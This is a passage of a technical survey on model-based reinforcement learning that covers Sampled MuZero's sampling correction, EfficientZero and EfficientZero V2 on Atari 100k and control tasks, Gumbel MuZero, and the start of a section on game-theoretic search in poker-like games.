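Suppose a robot arm's policy puts 90% of its probability on gentle swings and 10% on hard ones. Each kind covers an equal range of forces, with the probability spread evenly within it. If the program draws 20 swings from the policy itself, about 18 will be gentle and 2 hard. Because β equals π here, the two cancel and every draw gets the same prior of 1/20. The priors of the gentle swings add up to about 0.9 and those of the hard swings to about 0.1, matching the policy.

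Suppose the program uses the policy's density as the prior, as Yang and colleagues did. Each gentle swing gets nine times the prior of each hard one, and there are already nine times as many gentle swings. This counts the policy's preference twice, so the hard swings' share falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

The correction also lets the program draw from a flatter distribution than its policy. At a temperature of 2, β is proportional to the square root of π, so gentle swings are only three times as likely as hard ones. Twenty draws then contain about 15 gentle swings and 5 hard ones. Because the ratio π/β is three times as large for a gentle swing, the gentle swings get 45 shares out of 50, or 0.9 again. The search examines more hard swings without giving them more total weight.

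At the root, the program mixes random noise into β and π, as MuZero does with its priors, so that it occasionally draws actions that have low probability under the policy. In the control experiments, Hubert and colleagues used K = 20 with 50 simulations per move, and evaluated all 20 root actions once before the search began.

### What the theorem guarantees

The correction comes from a general result about improving a policy from samples. Write ℐπ for the improved policy, meaning the one that a search over every action would produce from π. The result covers any improvement rule of the form ℐπ(a|s) = f(s, a, Z(s)), in which the other actions affect the probability of action *a* only through a single normalizing number Z. The version based on samples is

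ℐ̂π(a|s) = (β̂/β)(a|s) · f(s, a, Ẑ(s))

with Ẑ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For any quantity X that depends on the action, the theorem states:

E[X | s], with a drawn from ℐπ, = lim (K→∞) Σₐ ℐ̂π(a|s) · X(s, a)

As the number of draws K grows, an average over the sampled actions approaches the average the full search would have given. For large K the error is approximately normal with variance σ²/K, so quadrupling K halves the typical error. X can be the negative logarithm of the network's probability for the action, which makes the average the policy's training loss, or the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which makes the average the value to send up the tree.

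The constant σ² is the variance of f · X / β when the program draws actions from β. It is large when the improved policy gives high probability to actions that are unlikely under β. The estimate is therefore noisiest when the policy most needs improvement.

MuZero's search fits this form only approximately. Hubert and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis showing that its visit counts roughly follow λ · π(a) / (Z − Q(a)), where λ depends on the number of simulations and the PUCT constant. If we replace π with π̂, the ratio β̂/β appears as a factor in front, as the sampled formula requires. The visit counts therefore already include the correction, and the program can use them unchanged.

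The program could instead search with the original priors and multiply the visit counts by β̂/β afterward. This is equally valid in theory, but Hubert and colleagues expected it to be unstable because visit counts are coarse. With 50 simulations, the smallest nonzero share of visits is 0.02. If one of the 20 draws is an action with β = 0.001, its β̂ is 0.05 and the ratio is 50, so a single visit to it counts as 50 × 0.02 = 1. An action with β = 0.5 that came up in ten of the draws has a ratio of 1, so 40 visits to it count as 0.8, less than the single visit to the rare action. If the correction goes into the prior, the search can still find out that the rare action is bad and stop visiting it.

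The theorem applies only in the limit as K goes to infinity, so the quality of the result with 20 draws from 5.6 × 10¹⁷ actions must be judged from the experiments.

### What a small sample misses

When the program draws K actions from its policy, the chance of missing an action with prior p is (1 − p)^K. For a prior of 0.05, this is 0.36 with 20 draws and 0.08 with 50. For a prior of 0.01, the chances are 0.82 and 0.61. In ordinary MuZero, the exploration term for such an action grows as the search visits the alternatives, so a long enough search will try it. In Sampled MuZero, if an action is not drawn at a node, the search cannot try it there, no matter how many simulations it runs.

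These numbers overstate the loss. Hubert and colleagues point out that MuZero with a limited number of simulations visits only high-prior moves, so sampling mostly removes actions that the search would not have visited. The program also draws a new sample in every search. Over ten searches of similar positions with 20 draws each, the chance of missing the action with probability 0.05 every time is about 0.00004. Once a search finds that the action is good, training raises its prior and later searches draw it more often. Sampling therefore does more harm to a single decision, such as the one winning move in a game, than to what the program learns over many games. But if the policy gives an action almost no probability, even thousands of searches may never draw it.

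### Results in Go and Ms. Pacman

Go allows a direct test because its list of moves is short enough to search in full. Hubert and colleagues trained Sampled MuZero with K = 15, 25, 50 and 100 samples from the 362 moves (every point on the board, plus passing) and compared each version with a MuZero that considered all 362. Playing strength rose with K, and the version with 50 samples, about 14% of the moves, came close to the full MuZero.

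In Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few for efficient learning, while three brought performance close to that of the full search. Both experiments used one seed per setting, so small differences between settings are unreliable, though performance generally improved with more samples in both games.

Go is probably a harder test of sampling than robot control, because a winning move can be right next to a losing one. Nearly equal forces on a robot's joint usually have nearly equal effects, so a sample that misses the best force will often include one almost as good.

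### Results in simulated control

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of physics simulations in which a program moves bodies such as a cheetah, a humanoid or a robot arm. Hubert and colleagues compared Sampled MuZero with DMPO and D4PG, two strong methods that learn without planning, and gave those methods larger networks than usual to make the comparison fairer. Across three seeds per task, Sampled MuZero performed well throughout, and its lead was clearest on the hardest tasks, such as making the humanoid run and handling objects with an arm. It also learned from camera images alone, including on tasks with the humanoid, which has 21 controls.

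Sampled MuZero also scored higher than Dreamer, another program that learns a model, on all 20 tasks in a comparison that used images as input and 5 million steps of training. The margin was small on some tasks (838 against 833 for swinging up a pendulum) and large on others (986 against 499 for spinning an object with a finger).

On the humanoid running task, with six seeds per setting, sampling K = 3 actions was enough to learn a good policy, and more than 10 samples brought no visible improvement. Three can be enough because the search only has to find which sampled actions are better than the policy's average, not the best of all 5.6 × 10¹⁷ actions. Training then shifts the policy slightly toward the better ones, and these shifts add up over millions of steps.

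Hubert and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected priors on the same task, with three seeds per setting. With few samples, the uncorrected prior performed much worse when the program did not evaluate the root actions before the search. Evaluating them first reduced the gap, because the search then relied more on values and less on priors, but the corrected prior was still better.

The largest action space tested belonged to a humanoid with 56 controls, which had to forage, reach a target, run past walls and run over gaps. Sampled MuZero beat the previously published results on all four tasks with less than a tenth of the environment steps. Each task had only one seed, and the comparison figures come from earlier papers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment does show that the method can work with 56 action dimensions, whereas A0C and its successor had been tested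 only on pendulums.

The Real-World RL benchmark adds complications that often make learning programs fail outside the laboratory, such as delays, missing observations and randomness. It has three levels of difficulty. To handle missing observations, Hubert and colleagues gave the network a memory of earlier steps. Each cell below shows Sampled MuZero's score, followed by the best score among DMPO, D4PG and STACX, three methods that learn without planning. All scores are out of 1,000.

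| Difficulty | Cartpole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 861 / 734 | 960 / 512 | 987 / 866 | 289 / 103 |
| Medium | 517 / 399 | 449 / 94 | 946 / 466 | 109 / 1.3 |
| Hard | 245 / 138 | 71 / 63 | 348 / 352 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

Hubert and colleagues conclude that Sampled MuZero significantly outperformed the other methods at all three levels. The table supports this for the easy and medium versions. At the hard level, Sampled MuZero leads clearly only on Cartpole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart. It is slightly ahead on Walker and tied on Quadruped. On the hard Humanoid task, every method scores between 1.2 and 1.4, so none of them learned anything useful and their ranking is not meaningful.

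### Where the method stops

Sampled MuZero's model is deterministic, like MuZero's, even though the Real-World RL tasks include randomness. Such a model can overrate risky plans, as in the example of the box with the bear. This may have contributed to the collapse on the hard Humanoid task, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the three methods that don't plan also failed.

Hubert and colleagues expect that sampling actions and sampling outcomes would be straightforward to combine in principle, but the combined search would need a lot of computation. With 20 sampled actions and 20 possible outcomes for each, there are 400 states to consider one turn ahead, and their search runs only 50 simulations.

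The method also depends heavily on the policy, because the search can only choose among actions that the policy proposes. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly sampling can fail without good proposals. In its example, a chain of states, one action out of ten leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner with a perfect model and perfect values draws 1,000 random action sequences and keeps the best. The probability that it finds the right sequence is about 0.63 when the sequences are 3 steps long and about 10⁻⁷ when they are 10 steps long.

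If a policy gave the right action a probability of 0.5 at every step, 1,000 draws would find the 10-step sequence with a probability of about 0.62. Good plans therefore come mostly from the policy, and the search mainly chooses among them. If the policy gives the right action a very low probability at even one step, the search can miss the whole sequence.

### Continuous planning in 2025 and 2026

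Sampled MuZero's results show that planning with MCTS can work in continuous action spaces. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, calls such planning infeasible, which is too strong as a general claim. Many researchers do use model predictive control instead, in which the program searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and then plans again.

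Chang and colleagues name TD-MPC2 as the state of the art in this family. It draws candidate sequences partly at random and partly from its policy. It scores each one by running it through the learned model and adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the last state. It uses the best sequences to decide where to draw the next batch, and after several rounds it picks one of the good sequences. Planners of this kind often look only about three steps ahead, partly to keep the search space small and partly because the model's errors grow with every step.

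These repeated rounds let the planner move away from the policy's proposals. A Sampled MuZero node keeps the K actions it drew at the start, while TD-MPC2 keeps moving its samples toward actions that have scored well. *PILOT* (2026) depends on this ability to move. Its planner starts from the actions a robot policy suggests and departs from them when its model predicts a better result, so a policy that is unreliable by itself can still be a useful starting point. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses an idea closer to MuZero's. It trains the policy on the planner's entire distribution over actions, and the policy then supplies the planner's next proposals.

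Researchers have continued to develop tree search alongside these methods. EfficientZero V2 also samples its actions. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) uses the approach of Hubert and colleagues to search over continuous actions for a simulated ant, cheetah and humanoid. The search follows many paths through the tree at once, which suits graphics processors, and discounts paths that end at the same leaf because they add no new information. It matched or beat two common ways of running tree search in parallel. The paper's mathematical guarantees assume a finite number of actions and an exact deterministic model, so they don't cover the continuous experiments.

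Progressive widening is also still in use. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) combines it with a learned policy to plan how a robot should pick up and place objects. Other researchers return to a short list of actions, but have a network learn the list. *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) learns discrete actions from data and runs MCTS over them, and *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) searches over the likeliest few of a set of learned codes that stand for stretches of behavior. In both cases the search can again score everything on its list, but it can never choose an action that the list leaves out, whereas Sampled MuZero might still draw that action the next time it samples.

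Observations can be continuous as well as actions, for instance when a robot must locate itself from noisy sensor readings alone. The tree then has infinitely many branches at both action and observation nodes. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) notes that planners usually handle this with progressive widening too, and that existing methods had no performance guarantees for continuous observations.

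## EfficientZero and learning to plan from two hours of play

Sampled MuZero needed millions of environment steps to learn its control tasks, and AlphaZero played 21 million games to learn Go. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

In a simulator, gathering this much experience takes only computing power, because a program can play thousands of games at once. A robot can gather experience only as fast as its motors move, and it can break things while it learns. In a hospital, each environment step would be a decision about a real patient. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to reorient objects from camera images. At ten interactions per second, that would take a real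 robot almost four months of nonstop work.

Ye and colleagues modified MuZero to learn from far less experience and called the result EfficientZero. After about two hours of play per game, it scored higher than human testers on a standard set of Atari games, by both the mean and the median. It made up for much of the reduction in play by doing more search.

### What Atari 100k measures

The benchmark, Atari 100k, consists of 26 Atari games. A program gets 100,000 environment steps in each game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, 50,000 times as many, and MuZero Reanalyze used 200 million, 500 times as many.

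Because the games use very different point scales, researchers convert each result into a human-normalized score:

score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

This is the scale used for MuZero's Atari results, with 1 in place of 100%. In Pong, random play earns −20.7 points and the human tester earned 14.6. EfficientZero earned 20.1, so its score on this scale is 40.8 / 35.3, or about 1.16. According to Ye and colleagues, the human testers also had about two hours to get used to each game. But they had a large head start, since an adult already knows what a ball or a ladder is.

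The mean of these scores can be misleading. In Breakout, the human tester earned only 30.5 points, so a program that earns 414 gets a score of 14.3, which adds 0.55 to the mean over 26 games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) name Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that inflate the mean this way. Many researchers therefore also report the median, or the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the results after dropping the best and worst quarters.

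MuZero does poorly on this benchmark. Ye and colleagues' implementation of it had a mean of 0.562 and a median of 0.227, while SPR, an earlier method that doesn't search, reached 0.704 and 0.415. Ye and colleagues traced MuZero's poor results to three problems and made one change to address each.

### Tying predicted states to real ones

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies. In many Atari games most steps give no reward, the value targets are estimates, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the same half-trained model. These signals are enough with billions of frames, but Ye and colleagues argue that the model cannot learn how a game works from them in 100,000 steps.

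The stored games contain a much richer signal, because they include the screen that followed each action. The dynamics function g predicts the next latent state from the current one, ŝₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ). The representation function h can also encode the real next screen, sₜ₊₁ = h(oₜ₊₁). The two should agree, so EfficientZero adds a consistency loss that pulls the prediction toward the encoding:

L_consistency = −cos( P₂(P₁(ŝₜ₊₁)), sg[P₁(sₜ₊₁)] )

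Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks used only for this comparison. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training moves the prediction toward the encoding but not the reverse. The encoding is the target because it comes from the real screen. Stopping the gradient also makes the networks less likely to encode every screen as the same vector, which would make every prediction trivially correct.

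This design comes from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabeled images. EfficientZero applies the loss at each of the five steps for which it unrolls the model during training, and weights it twice as heavily as the policy loss and eight times as heavily as the value loss. Each latent state contains 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 numbers, so each step gives the model far more to learn from than a single reward does. SPR had already used a similar loss, but only to improve its network's representation of observations, whereas EfficientZero also searches with the model that the loss trains.

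To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues froze two models, one trained with the loss and one without, and trained a decoder to turn their latent states back into screen images. The decoder produced good images of the current screen from both models. For states that the dynamics function had predicted up to five steps ahead, it could recover the basic picture only from the model trained with the loss.

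This doesn't prove that the other model's latent states had lost the information the search needs, because they could hold it in a form the decoder can't read. Ye and colleagues describe the problem as a shift between the states h produces and the states g produces. This shift does harm because the policy and value networks have to work on both kinds of state.

### Predicting the sum of rewards

The search needs an estimate of how much reward a line of play will bring, and MuZero predicts that reward one step at a time. Ye and colleagues use Pong to show why this is difficult. If the player stands still while the ball flies past, anyone can see that the player will lose the point, but not on exactly which frame. The model also has trouble predicting the exact frame, and its predicted states get less accurate with every step.

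But the search never needs the exact frame. When it evaluates a line of k steps, it uses

Q = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv

where the r's are predicted rewards, v is the value of the last state and γ is the discount. Only the sum of the rewards matters, and Ye and colleagues call this sum the value prefix. EfficientZero predicts it directly with an LSTM, a network with a memory, which reads the predicted latent states in order and outputs the total so far after each one. Since training covers only five steps at a time, the search restarts the LSTM's memory every five steps.

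In principle, predicting each step's reward separately could work as well. If a point is equally likely to be lost on step three or step four, predicting −0.5 for each gives the correct total of −1. This is hard to learn from little data because the network can instead memorize the step on which each recorded point fell. Ye and colleagues tested this on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps, split into training and validation data. Predicting single rewards gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on the validation data, which usually means the single-reward model had memorized its examples.

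The value prefix reduces the harm from uncertain reward timing but does not represent the uncertainty. EfficientZero's model still predicts one next state per action, so it can overrate risky plans, the problem that Stochastic MuZero added chance nodes to address.

### Refreshing old value targets

MuZero's value target includes the rewards that followed a position in a stored game, and those rewards depend on how the program was playing at the time. If it played badly then and has since improved, the target will be too low. A program with billions of frames can train mostly on recent games, but one with only two hours of play has to reuse its earliest and worst games.

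EfficientZero changes the target to

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ + γˡ · νₜ₊ₗ

The u's are the recorded rewards, and ν is the average value at the root of a new search, which the program runs from the position l steps later with its latest networks. The number of recorded rewards, l, depends on the age of the data:

l = 5 − ⌊age / 30,000⌋, but never less than 1

Age is the number of training steps since the program played the game, and the brackets mean rounding down. A fresh game contributes five recorded rewards, and a game that is 70,000 steps old contributes three. The older the game, the more the target relies on the current model instead of the old player's results.

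MuZero Reanalyze reran its search on old games, and *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to learning from a fixed set of stored data. EfficientZero relies heavily on repeating searches, recomputing the policy targets for 99% of its training data and the value targets for all of it. Training takes 120,000 updates on 256 stored sequences each, so even one new search per sequence would add up to about 31 million searches, compared with 100,000 during play. Training takes about seven hours per game on four graphics cards.

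Ye and colleagues compared the targets in Up N Down, a driving game, with estimates of the true values. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for the oldest games and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the newest. It helped for games of every age, but the corrected targets for the oldest games were still less accurate than the uncorrected ones for the newest.

EfficientZero also changes how MuZero rescales the values in each search tree. MuZero stretches them to fill the range from 0 to 1, which turns tiny differences into large ones when the values are nearly identical, as they can be early in training. In a tree whose values range from 0 to 0.0001, for example, values of 0.00001 and 0.00005 become 0.1 and 0.5. EfficientZero never divides by a range smaller than 0.01, so meaningless differences have little effect on the search.

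### Results and ablations

EfficientZero reached a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090. These figures come from the paper's results table and match the individual game scores listed there, though the running text gives 1.904 and 1.160. DQN, the 2015 program that made Atari a standard test, reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on these games with 500 times as much data.

Ye and colleagues also removed each of the three changes in turn and retrained the program on all 26 games:

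| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the corrected value target | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The consistency loss matters most. Without it, the score in Road Runner fell from 17,751 to 2,700, and in Pong the program went from winning easily to narrowly losing. Results got much worse in 21 games, improved a little in four and stayed the same in Freeway, so Ye and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that all games got much worse.

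Removing the value prefix cut EfficientZero's score by more than half in Qbert, from 13,782 to 6,360, but only from 20.1 to 16.8 in Pong. The results for these two games run against the suggestion in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that the value prefix matters more where rewards are rare, as in Pong, than where they are frequent, as in Qbert.

The corrected value target counts fewer rewards from older play and uses a value from a new search. A further test on eight games removed each change separately. Without the shorter reward count, the score on Up N Down fell from 10,238 to 4,772 and on Qbert from 15,269 to 7,945. Without the new search value, the scores were 9,926 and 14,738, close to the full version's. Pong and Seaquest scores got noticeably worse without it, but most of the benefit came from counting fewer rewards from older play, which needs no extra computation.

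These comparisons are noisy because each score averages only three training runs. In Asterix, the three runs of the full program scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031, while the same program averaged 6,219 in the eight-game test. The consistency loss had a large effect across many games, which is hard to explain by luck, but the ranking of the other two changes is less certain.

### Where EfficientZero stays far below humans

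EfficientZero beat the human testers in 14 of the 26 games, barely enough for a median above 1. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th best results, which were 1.16 in Pong and 1.02 in Qbert. If the Qbert result had been lower than the next best, Freeway, the median would have been about 0.95.

In several of the other games, the program hardly learned to play. In Private Eye, a detective game, it earned 97 points against the human tester's 69,571, or about 0.1% of the human level. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it earned 1,100 against 42,055, or 2.5%. It also stayed below 10% in Chopper Command, Frostbite, Amidar and Alien.

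Private Eye rarely gives points, and a program that never finds them has nothing to learn from. None of the changes in EfficientZero addresses this. A more accurate model helps the program plan around rewards it has already found, but doesn't direct it toward new ones. Three of the other methods in Ye and colleagues' comparison scored slightly higher than EfficientZero in the game, but none got past 220 points.

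Freeway shows a different kind of failure. The player has to cross a busy road, and EfficientZero scored exactly 21.8 in all three runs. MuZero and every ablated version of EfficientZero also scored 21.8. These results suggest that all of the programs had settled on the same simple strategy, and that improving the model did not change it.

### Gumbel MuZero and very short searches

EfficientZero runs 50 search simulations for each move and searches old positions repeatedly, so shorter searches would save a lot of computation. But ordinary MCTS can fail with few simulations, and Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) show in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that it can even make the policy worse.

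Their example has three actions, with values 0, 0 and 1 and policy priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the program draws an action from its policy, it earns 0.2 on average. If it instead uses two simulations to evaluate the two actions with the highest priors, it finds that both are worth 0 and picks one of them, so it never chooses the third action and always earns 0.

Their program, Gumbel MuZero, avoids this by choosing its candidates at random. For each action, it draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds the action's logit, the raw score from which the network computes the policy prior. The action with the highest g(a) + logit(a) is distributed exactly as if the program had drawn it from its policy, and the actions with the n highest sums are equivalent to n draws without repeats.

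The program tries these n actions in the search and gets a value q(a) for each. It then plays the action with the highest

g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. It uses the same random numbers g(a) as before, and this is what makes the guarantee work. Let x be the action with the highest sum before the search and y the one with the highest sum afterward. If y is a different action, it started out behind x and overtook it, which is possible only if q(y) is greater than q(x). So y is never worse than x. Since x is a plain draw from the policy, playing y is on average at least as good as playing without search.

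In the three-action example, two draws without repeats include the good action with probability about 0.49. If σ gives the values enough weight, the program then plays that action, so its average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

When more simulations are available, the program spreads them over the candidates using Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it gives each candidate about three simulations, drops the worse half, gives the remaining eight about six each, and continues until the last two get about 25 each. This suits the root of the tree, where only the quality of the final choice matters, not the quality of the moves tried during the search.

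Danihelka and colleagues also changed what the network learns from the search. MuZero trains its policy toward the visit counts, so a search with two simulations teaches the policy to avoid every untried action. Gumbel MuZero instead gives each untried action the policy's estimated average value and trains toward softmax(logits + σ(q)), where the softmax turns the sums into probabilities. An action's probability rises relative to the untried ones only if the search found the action better than that average, and falls only if the search found it worse.

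On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with two. On the full Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero was at least as strong as MuZero, so the new method does not appear to weaken play when many simulations are available. Danihelka and colleagues allowed the Go programs 800 simulations when testing their strength, so the low-simulation Go results show that Gumbel MuZero can learn from very small searches, not that it plays well with them.

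The guarantee also assumes that the search evaluates each action correctly. With a learned model, the values contain errors, and a short search has few simulations to average them out.

### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero could not handle continuous actions, so Ye and colleagues tested it on three simple control tasks by dividing each control into five discrete values. This quickly becomes infeasible as the number of joints grows. EfficientZero V2 handles continuous actions by combining Gumbel search with Sampled MuZero's method of searching only a few sampled actions.

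In control tasks, V2 samples 16 actions at the root and runs 32 simulations. Some actions come from the current policy and the rest from a flatter version of it, so that the search also tries actions that are unlikely under the policy. Deeper in the tree, V2 samples fewer actions and only from the policy, which leaves more simulations for looking further ahead.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best sampled action is at least as good as the policy's average as the number of samples goes to infinity. On average over many draws, the same holds for any number of samples, because the best of a group can't be worse than the group's mean. As with Gumbel MuZero, this assumes the values are correct.

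V2 also relies less than EfficientZero on old rewards. Its value target can be the average value at the root of a new search, which is computed entirely from rewards and values that the model predicts. This target is inaccurate when the model is poor, so V2 uses ordinary targets, which include recorded rewards, for the first 40,000 training steps. After that, it uses ordinary targets only for the 20,000 most recent steps of play, which are not yet out of date. V2 scored 61,810 in Asterix with this mixed target, compared with 26,023 with ordinary targets alone, and 16,058 in Qbert, compared with 9,463.

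The new search helped most when many joints had to move together. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot walks, V2 scored 926 out of 1,000 with its own search and 255 with Sampled MuZero's. On swinging up a pole on a cart, which has a single control, the two searches scored 795 and 789.

Wang and colleagues report that V2 did better than DreamerV3 in 50 of 66 tasks. DreamerV3 is a program that learns its policy inside a learned model and doesn't use tree search. Counting the scores in their tables gives a different total:

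| Benchmark | V2 higher | DreamerV3 higher | Tie | No DreamerV3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Control from joint positions and similar data | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Control from camera images | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 56 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The claimed total of 50 is therefore lower than the tables support, but the count also depends on which DreamerV3 scores are used. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a search-free method, takes its DreamerV3 scores from the original DreamerV3 paper, and some are much higher than those in Wang and colleagues' table. With these scores, DreamerV3 would beat V2 in Battle Zone, Boxing and Chopper Command, and V2's total would fall to 53 or fewer. V2 leads either way, though some of its wins are very small, such as 945 against 940 for making a simulated walker stand.

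On the 20 control tasks without images, TD-MPC2, the planner that repeatedly resamples action sequences, had a slightly higher mean score than V2 (741 against 723). It needed far more computation, predicting 9,216 latent states for each decision, while V2 predicts 32.

### Search-based and search-free methods in 2025 and 2026

On Atari 100k, Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 for V2. The game scores in the same table instead give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23. V2 scored zero in Freeway.

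V2's closest competitor is BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), which uses no search and periodically resets parts of its large network during training. BBF has a mean score of 2.247 and a median of 0.917, and V2 scores higher in 16 of the 26 games.

A year later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named V2 as the state of the art. It compared its own method only with other learned-model programs that don't look ahead, and the best mean among those was 1.46.

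In 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues improved BBF by training five copies of it and averaging their value estimates. Their program, MeanQ-BBF, reached an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for ordinary BBF in the same experiment, but used about eight times as much computation. They did not compare it with V2. The IQM of V2's 26 game averages is about 1.3, and BBF's published scores give about 1.1, so search still appears to lead. The comparison is rough because Feigenbaum and colleagues computed their IQM over individual runs and, to save computation, trained with two network updates per environment step, while BBF does best with eight.

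Search-based methods hold the best results, but we can't be sure how much of their lead comes from search. The consistency loss, the change that helped EfficientZero most, can also be used without search. BBF, which doesn't search, trains its network to predict future latent states with a similar loss taken from SPR. The leading programs also differ in network size, training schedule and value targets. A clean test would keep all of these the same and switch off only the search.

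Search-free learned-model programs can also need much less computation. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes one that trains in 1.5 hours on a single graphics processor, although it is designed for good scores at high speed rather than record scores.

Other researchers have built on the search-based programs. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds to EfficientZero V2 a model that represents a scene as separate objects. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single planning program, ScaleZero, on all 26 games together. Its mean score was higher than that of 26 separately trained specialists, but its median was slightly lower. ScaleZero did particularly well in Seaquest, a game in which EfficientZero had made little progress.

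## Student of Games and planning when players hold private information

Stochastic MuZero, Sampled MuZero and EfficientZero play games in which no opponent has private information. But in poker, each player holds cards that the other cannot see, and in the board game Scotland Yard, detectives chase a fugitive whose position they usually don't know. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021; peer-reviewed version in *Science Advances*, 2023) presents a program, SoG, that plays both of these games, as well as chess and Go, with a single algorithm. SoG replaces MCTS with a search based on game theory, and most of its parts come from research on poker.

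### Why the value of a position depends on beliefs

Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, are playing for a pot of two chips. The bettor is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. The caller has a middling hand that beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The bettor may bet one chip, and the caller may then call or fold. Calling wins three chips against a weak hand and loses one against a strong hand. Folding wins and loses no further chips.

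Assume the bettor always bets a strong hand. If it also bluffs with a third of its weak hands, a quarter of its bets are bluffs, and calling is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. Calling is worth −1 if the bettor never bluffs, and +1 if it bluffs with every weak hand, because half of its bets are then bluffs. The caller sees the same cards and the same bet in all three cases, so the position has no single value that a search tree could store.

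The caller must also be unpredictable. The bettor will stop bluffing if the caller always calls, and will bluff every time if the caller always folds. The caller does best to call two times out of three. A bluff then wins the two chips a third of the time and loses one chip two thirds of the time, so bluffing gains the bettor nothing on average.

An ordinary search cannot find this mixture. When both players play optimally, calling and folding are both worth 0, so comparing their values does not show that the player should call two thirds of the time. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent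 who plays this way, every choice is worth 0, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares values cannot recover the percentages. The value of a bluff, unlike that of a chess move, depends on how often the player makes it.

### Guessing the hidden state

Determinisation is a simple way to reuse ordinary search. The program guesses the hidden information, searches as though the guess were known to be true, repeats this for many guesses, and combines the results.

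The method fails because it plans with knowledge the player will never have. In the betting example where the opponent bluffs with a third of weak hands, the search calls whenever it guesses a weak hand and folds whenever it guesses a strong one, so it values facing a bet at 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.75 chips. The real caller can't tell the two cases apart, so facing a bet is actually worth 0. The program therefore steers toward such situations too often.

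Information set MCTS fixes part of this. It guesses the hidden cards again at the start of each simulation but keeps one set of statistics for all the situations the player can't tell apart, so its moves can't depend on hidden cards. Schmid and colleagues tested it in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and starts with each player putting one chip in the pot. They tried searches of 10 to 10,000 simulations with many settings. Against the best possible reply to its strategy, the best version still lost 0.465 chips per hand relative to perfect play.

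The best result at each search size improved from 1,738 to 1,094, 601 and 465 as the number of simulations rose from 10 to 10,000, so the experiment does not show where the method would level off. But with one group of settings the result got slightly worse between 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, and determinisation is not guaranteed to reach optimal play however long it runs.

Determinised programs can still play well. *AlphaZe∗∗* combines determinised search with AlphaZero-style training and reports respectable playing strength, despite the warnings of Brown and colleagues. The strongest Scotland Yard program before SoG also used determinisation. But good results against particular opponents are weak evidence of optimal play, because those opponents may not look for a program's weaknesses. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that match results in games with hidden information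 have repeatedly been a poor guide to how close a strategy is to perfect play.

### Public belief states and equilibrium

An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. It covers all the situations that player can't tell apart. The public state is what everyone can see. Brown and colleagues give an example in which two players roll two dice each, and each player shows one die and hides the other. A player knows three of the four dice, so six situations are possible. Someone who sees only the two visible dice has to consider 36.

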